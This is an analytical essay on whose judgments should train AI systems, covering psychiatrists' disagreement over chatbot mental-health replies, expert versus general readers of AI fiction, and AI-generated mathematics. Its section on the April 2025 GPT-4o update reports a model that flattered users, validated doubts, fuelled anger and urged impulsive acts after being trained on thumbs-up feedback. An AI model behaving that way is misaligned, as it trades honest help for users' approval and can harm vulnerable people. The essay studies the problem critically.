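Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied AI responses about mental health, where a bad answer can lead to a death. They wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each generated 90 responses. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a rubric for 90 minutes, then separately scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

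The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087, for whether a response made the limits of AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the best figure only to 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to users with ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in the paper's results hallucinations produced slightly more than either.

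Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement is principled, meaning that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy. In interviews after the scoring, psychiatrist A said they always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help, and C about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances.

The claim is most convincing for the factor on which the raters agreed least, whether a response made the limits of AI clear. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are understandable, and more practice with the rubric might not have changed anyone's mind.

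But the conflict may be narrower than the low correlation suggests. A and C would probably agree about whether a response contains the reminder. They disagree about how many points it is worth, and the rubric combined both judgments into one number. Asking about the reminder and the referral separately might have removed much of the disagreement.

The statistical case for the claim is weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 on this factor. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is stricter throughout. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rated any response higher than another. Since C gave nearly every response a 2, a difference in strictness is the more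 likely explanation.

They also say that C's scores fit together, because C found the responses both less helpful and more harmful than the others did. That depends on what C's average of about 4.7 for severity of harm means. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor in the rubric, but it treats a high harm score as bad when it discusses C. If 5 was the best score, C thought the responses were very safe, and the argument that C had a single consistent outlook fails.

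With three raters, each philosophy has only one representative, so nobody can tell whether a rater's scores reflect a clinical philosophy or a personal habit. Unlike the California State Fair's wine judges, who scored the same wine more than once, the psychiatrists scored each response only once, so some of their disagreement may be inconsistency. B's scores for empathy and for making limits clear had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that B may have scored both by overall impression. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists can't represent the profession and call for studies with other panels. A better test would ask perhaps 30 psychiatrists to state their approach in advance, give each of them some responses twice, and see whether those who share an approach give similar scores.

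Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, seem to have found the opposite. Three licensed clinicians rated 267 AI responses on seven dimensions and agreed 96 percent of the time about whether a response was adequate. But nearly all the responses seem to have been adequate. If three clinicians each called 99 percent of responses adequate at random, all three would agree about 97 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues also report that a majority agreed in every case, which is bound to happen when three people choose between two verdicts.

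The trained writers are a better example of experts who agree, with a kappa of 0.67 for quality. This may be partly because they chose between pairs of excerpts, and a strict reader and a lenient one can easily choose the same excerpt. If a company trains a reward model on comparisons, the psychiatrists' differences in strictness would matter less than one might think from their scores.

### Why trained readers differ from others

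In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained and general readers saw the same pairs, so their different choices must come from the readers or how they read. Trained readers may perceive more, as Hume thought his true judges did. They may have acquired a different taste. Or they may be reacting to signs that a machine wrote the text.

The writers' detailed reasons and their agreement about particular pairs suggest that they noticed things general readers missed. But the agreement could come from shared taste, and the detailed reasons from writing courses, which teach people to justify their opinions. The writers may also have read more carefully, since they earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour.

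Missing things also can't be the whole explanation. If general readers had seen no difference between the excerpts, they would have chosen the AI about half the time. They chose the prompted AI's prose as better written 57 percent of the time, so they must have liked something about it, such as how easy it was to follow. Noticing its clichés as well might have changed their minds, or they might not have cared.

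The two profiles Marco and colleagues found are what we would expect if training changes taste, though their groups read different stories. Most of the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were between 25 and 35 and came from similar American programmes, so they plausibly share a taste. If those programmes teach people to dislike explanation and value a distinctive voice, the graduates may agree closely without being better judges than anyone else.

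The effect of fine-tuning is the best evidence that signs of machine authorship matter. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers tended to like a text less the more it looked like AI to Pangram, but general readers did not. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between the groups. When judging quality, general readers chose the prompted AI about 30 percentage points more often than the writers did, but chose the fine-tuned AI only 12 points more often.

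The signs of AI writing don't seem to explain the whole gap either, since 12 points of it remained. The part that disappeared may not all be due to them, because fine-tuning probably improved the prose as well. A cliché is both a sign of AI writing and a fault, so a reader may dislike it without wondering who wrote the text. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' analysis, clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between looking like AI and losing the writers' approval, and three stylistic features together accounted for about 25 percent. The rest could be due to prejudice against machines or other faults that nobody measured.

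Experienced readers can also disagree about what such signs mean. Judges of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize praised the restraint and precision of a story by Jamir Nazir, while other readers took its style as evidence of AI (The Week, *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*). Nazir denied using AI. The prize's foundation later said it was satisfied that he had not, and the story won the overall prize (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

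An experiment to separate the three explanations would have to change one thing at a time, with trained and general readers on equal pay:

1. Editors add supposed signs of AI that aren't obviously faults, such as extra dashes, to some human passages. The researchers also tell some readers that a person wrote a passage and others that a machine did.
2. Editors plant a real fault in other passages, such as a narrator who knows something she couldn't know. Readers choose between the faulty and the original version and say what they noticed. The researchers then point out the fault and ask them to choose again.
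3. Experts from another tradition, such as editors of romance novels, do the same tasks.

If trained writers marked passages down for the dashes or the label and general readers didn't, the writers would be reacting to machine authorship. If general readers overlooked the planted fault but changed their choice once they saw it, they had perceived less than the writers. Some might change their choice only to please the researchers, so a comparison group should hear an equally confident complaint about something harmless. If the romance editors noticed the fault as often as the writers did but minded it less, the two groups would differ in taste.

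## Whose verdict should count when experts and users disagree

Even if researchers knew exactly why trained writers and general readers choose different excerpts, an AI company would still have to decide whose choices to train on. It could follow the users, follow the experts, or keep the two sets of ratings separate.

### The case for each answer

The case for counting the user's verdict is that the output is for her. She knows why she wanted it, what she already knew and whether it helped, whereas an expert rater usually sees only the request. If she likes easy, flowing prose and a graduate of a writing programme doesn't, it isn't obvious why her bedtime story should suit the graduate. Levinson answered a similar problem about ideal critics by saying that their pleasure is a sign of what other people might be missing. That gives her a reason to try the graduate's favourites occasionally,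 but it hardly justifies a company in giving her only those.

The case for trusting the expert is that people often ask a chatbot about things they don't understand, so they can't easily notice a mistake or an omission. They also like to hear that they are right. Someone who asks whether her plan for a café is sound may rate a reply highly because it praises the plan, then learn a year later that the café could never have covered its rent. An accountant with no attachment to the plan would have seen the problem.

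The third answer is to stop averaging. An average makes most sense if everyone is trying to measure the same thing and their differences are errors. Marco and colleagues reject that assumption for literature. They cite Bizzoni and colleagues, who found that readers of the same social or professional class judge consistently and proposed treating each class separately. Suppose critics give three stories 9, 2 and 6, and students give them 2, 9 and 6. The third story has the highest average, although it is neither group's favourite. A company that has to publish a single story might reasonably choose it, but a chatbot can write a different one for each reader.

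Marco and colleagues also cite a finding that training models on human preferences lowers their originality by about 30 percent, measured by how much of a text can be pieced together from snippets on the web. Pooled ratings might cause this drop if they favour safe choices, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of pooling from the training's other effects.

A company that records expert and user ratings separately can report accurately that users liked a reply. If they liked it because it flattered them, the company still doesn't know whether to act on their approval.

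### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to choose between experts' and users' verdicts when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

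OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable replies, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 4 and 8. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest reply wins by 5.8 to 4.8. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 6 to 5.5.

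Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback that had just shaped the model. The trial was therefore a poor check on whether that feedback had made the model worse.

OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new version at length. They know its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Some of them reported that the update "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a vague doubt against good numbers. It went with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025)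 wrote that the biggest miss was trusting the tests and trials over the testers.

The episode is strong evidence against relying on users' first reactions, but weaker evidence against trusting their judgment in general. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. User feedback after the release also helped show OpenAI its mistake, so someone who sides with users can say that users' considered opinion was right. But this defence is limited, because a person whom a chatbot has flattered for a year may be very satisfied with it.

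The evidence for trusting the testers is also weaker than it seems in hindsight. They gave almost no reasons for their verdict, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even a complete record would have been little evidence of the testers' reliability. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when user trials look good. That is sensible if a delay does much less harm than a bad release to the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

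Keeping the ratings apart might have helped during training, where a weighted sum hid the conflict. But when OpenAI decided on the release, it already had the users' approval and the testers' doubts separately, and it still had to choose between them. OpenAI has said that a single default personality can't suit everyone, and that users will be able to pick from several. This is a good way to handle preferences about brevity or warmth, but it would be a bad way to handle a user's wish to hear that every angry impulse is justified.

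### What the rating is for

Whether to defer to an expert depends largely on what the output is supposed to do. A man whose chest has hurt since the morning wants to stay alive, and whether a reply helps with that doesn't depend on whether he likes it. Waiting for his later opinion wouldn't fix the problem. If 95 out of 100 such men have only strained a muscle, a reply that tells all of them not to worry will satisfy those 95, and some of the other 5 may die before they can complain. A physician's verdict should decide whether the advice is right. The man is still the better judge of whether he understood it, and correct advice won't get him to a hospital if he can't follow it.

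When a woman asks for a poem for her friend's sixtieth birthday, her verdict should count for more than a poet's, because the poem succeeds if it touches the friend, and she knows the friend. A poet might cut a joke about a caravan as obscure when it is the one line the friend would have remembered. The woman can still use the poet's criticism without deferring to it. If the poet says that the second verse doesn't scan, she can read it aloud and decide for herself. But if she enters the same poem in a competition, she needs to know what experienced judges think.

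Advice on a moral dilemma is harder to rate. Suppose a man asks whether to move his father into a care home against the father's wishes. The man's satisfaction with the reply is a poor guide, because he may hope to hear that the convenient choice is right, and his father, who has the most at stake, won't be rating it. That seems to favour an expert, but moral experts have no public licence, and a company that trained its model on one panel's verdicts would give millions of people the same adviser. Fileva's worry about a town where everyone follows one adviser applies more strongly here.

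Raters could instead judge whether the reply gets the facts about care homes right, takes the father's side seriously and leaves the man better able to think about the decision. People who disagree about the verdict can often agree on these points. They can also agree that some verdicts are plainly wrong, such as advice to trick the father into signing away his house, so raters needn't ignore verdicts altogether.

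The person who asks for a research paper is rarely its main audience. She may be delighted with it, but its purpose is to tell other researchers something true that they didn't know and have reason to care about. Only people who know the field can judge whether it does, so unless she is one of them, she has little choice but to defer to them.

### When there is no cheap check

In mathematics, a machine can take over much of the work of such experts. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. Some of the proofs are also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For these proofs, a person still has to confirm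 that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, but nobody has to rely on an expert's word that the proof is correct.

Most of the results had no such check at first. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with formal code, about a third of the 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported formal code for about 42 percent of the main results. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

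A formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. After an earlier OpenAI release, specialists spent days reading a paper of nearly 250 pages. According to Scientific American, they thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Only people who knew that literature could have noticed this.

Experts can sometimes judge a result's importance very quickly. One of the new results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. He could say so without studying the proof because mathematicians had long agreed how much such a result would matter if true.

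That earlier agreement may not carry over to a proof nobody understands. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had written that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports. If mathematicians valued a problem partly because they expected to learn something from its solution, a solution they learn nothing from is worth less than they expected. Treating the number of solved problems as the goal would then be value capture. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

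Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher of the same surname), thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and it may likewise take many people to interpret an AI system's proof. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants each proof to be fully understandable by one person, but it doesn't show that people will actually interpret the AI's proofs.

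The Association for Human Mathematics was harsher than the medallists. The day after the release, AHM (2026) rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances the subject. Kontorovich was judging a theorem and the association was judging a way of publishing theorems, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But an outsider who asked "the experts" whether the release was good would get opposite answers, and would have to ask what each meant by good.

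Asking a model doesn't yet solve this problem. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a man who asked two models to rank the mathematical discoveries of the last three years. OpenAI's release supplied 81 percent of the entries in the ranking he described, but 59 percent of those in the top 100 from Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When the writer in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about a prominent result from the release, the reply was that the result was a serious hallucination.

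Research on AI has no equivalent of Lean. Other people can rerun an experiment, but they still have to decide whether it answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. They knew the questions best but may have undervalued approaches unlike their own, and two cases are too few to settle much.

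The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a harder case in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and part of it is conceptual, such as working out which arguments about future systems are sound. There may be no experiment to run or proof to check, so evaluators have to rely on argument and judgment, and experienced people often disagree. A company that trained a model on one group's verdicts might get a model good at persuading that group. Carlsmith suggests that evaluators can also examine the process behind a piece of work, as well as the finished product. That helps if they can recognise good reasoning, but they disagree partly about what good reasoning is.

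### Keeping more than the verdict

If experts disagree and nobody can easily check their verdicts, the most obvious way for a company to preserve what they know is to ask for written reasons. The reasons behind the three psychiatrists' conflicting scores, for instance, emerged only in interviews. But giving reasons takes time, and people sometimes make them up afterwards. If explaining a verdict takes as long as reaching it, asking for reasons every time doubles the time needed. Asking only when raters disagree would add less than a quarter if they disagreed as often as HealthBench's physicians did, but it would miss cases where everyone is wrong for the same reason.

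AGMAI is the group of nine mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about its release. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) similarly asks labs to publish their prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, how they chose the problems, and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also says that labs should help pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it. OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning for ten of the 372 families and promised to fund conferences, but it didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. AGMAI could only advise, since it has no decision-making power at any company.

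Recording dissent is easier, because a company only has to keep each rater's verdict alongside the average. It also guards against a false impression of agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by the advisory group, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group had said its involvement was not a validation. But a record isn't enough. In the GPT-4o case, the people who approved the update knew about the testers' doubts and overruled them. A company also needs to decide beforehand what kind of objection will stop a release, and accept that some of the releases it stops would have been harmless.

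A company could go further and label ratings by school, with one set from clinicians who put safety first and another from clinicians who care most about getting people to seek help. This would preserve each school's outlook, which an average would blur. It would also require several raters in each school, which adds to the cost. And if users choose the school they already agree with, they may end up in one of Nguyen's echo chambers. Marco and colleagues' two groups of readers suggest that such schools exist for fiction, but the researchers didn't train a writing model on either group's ratings, so their study doesn't show that readers would be happier with the result.

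Finally, developers can read some of the outputs themselves. OpenAI's testers were doing this when they sensed a problem that its automated tests had missed, and Fein and colleagues learned things from 50 pairs of stories that their accuracy figure didn't show. Reading takes skilled people's time, and developers who share a taste will tend to overlook the same faults. It also works only for things they are competent to judge. An engineer who spends an afternoon with a chatbot may well notice that it agrees with everything she says, but she will probably need a number theorist's help to judge a hundred-page proof in number theory.
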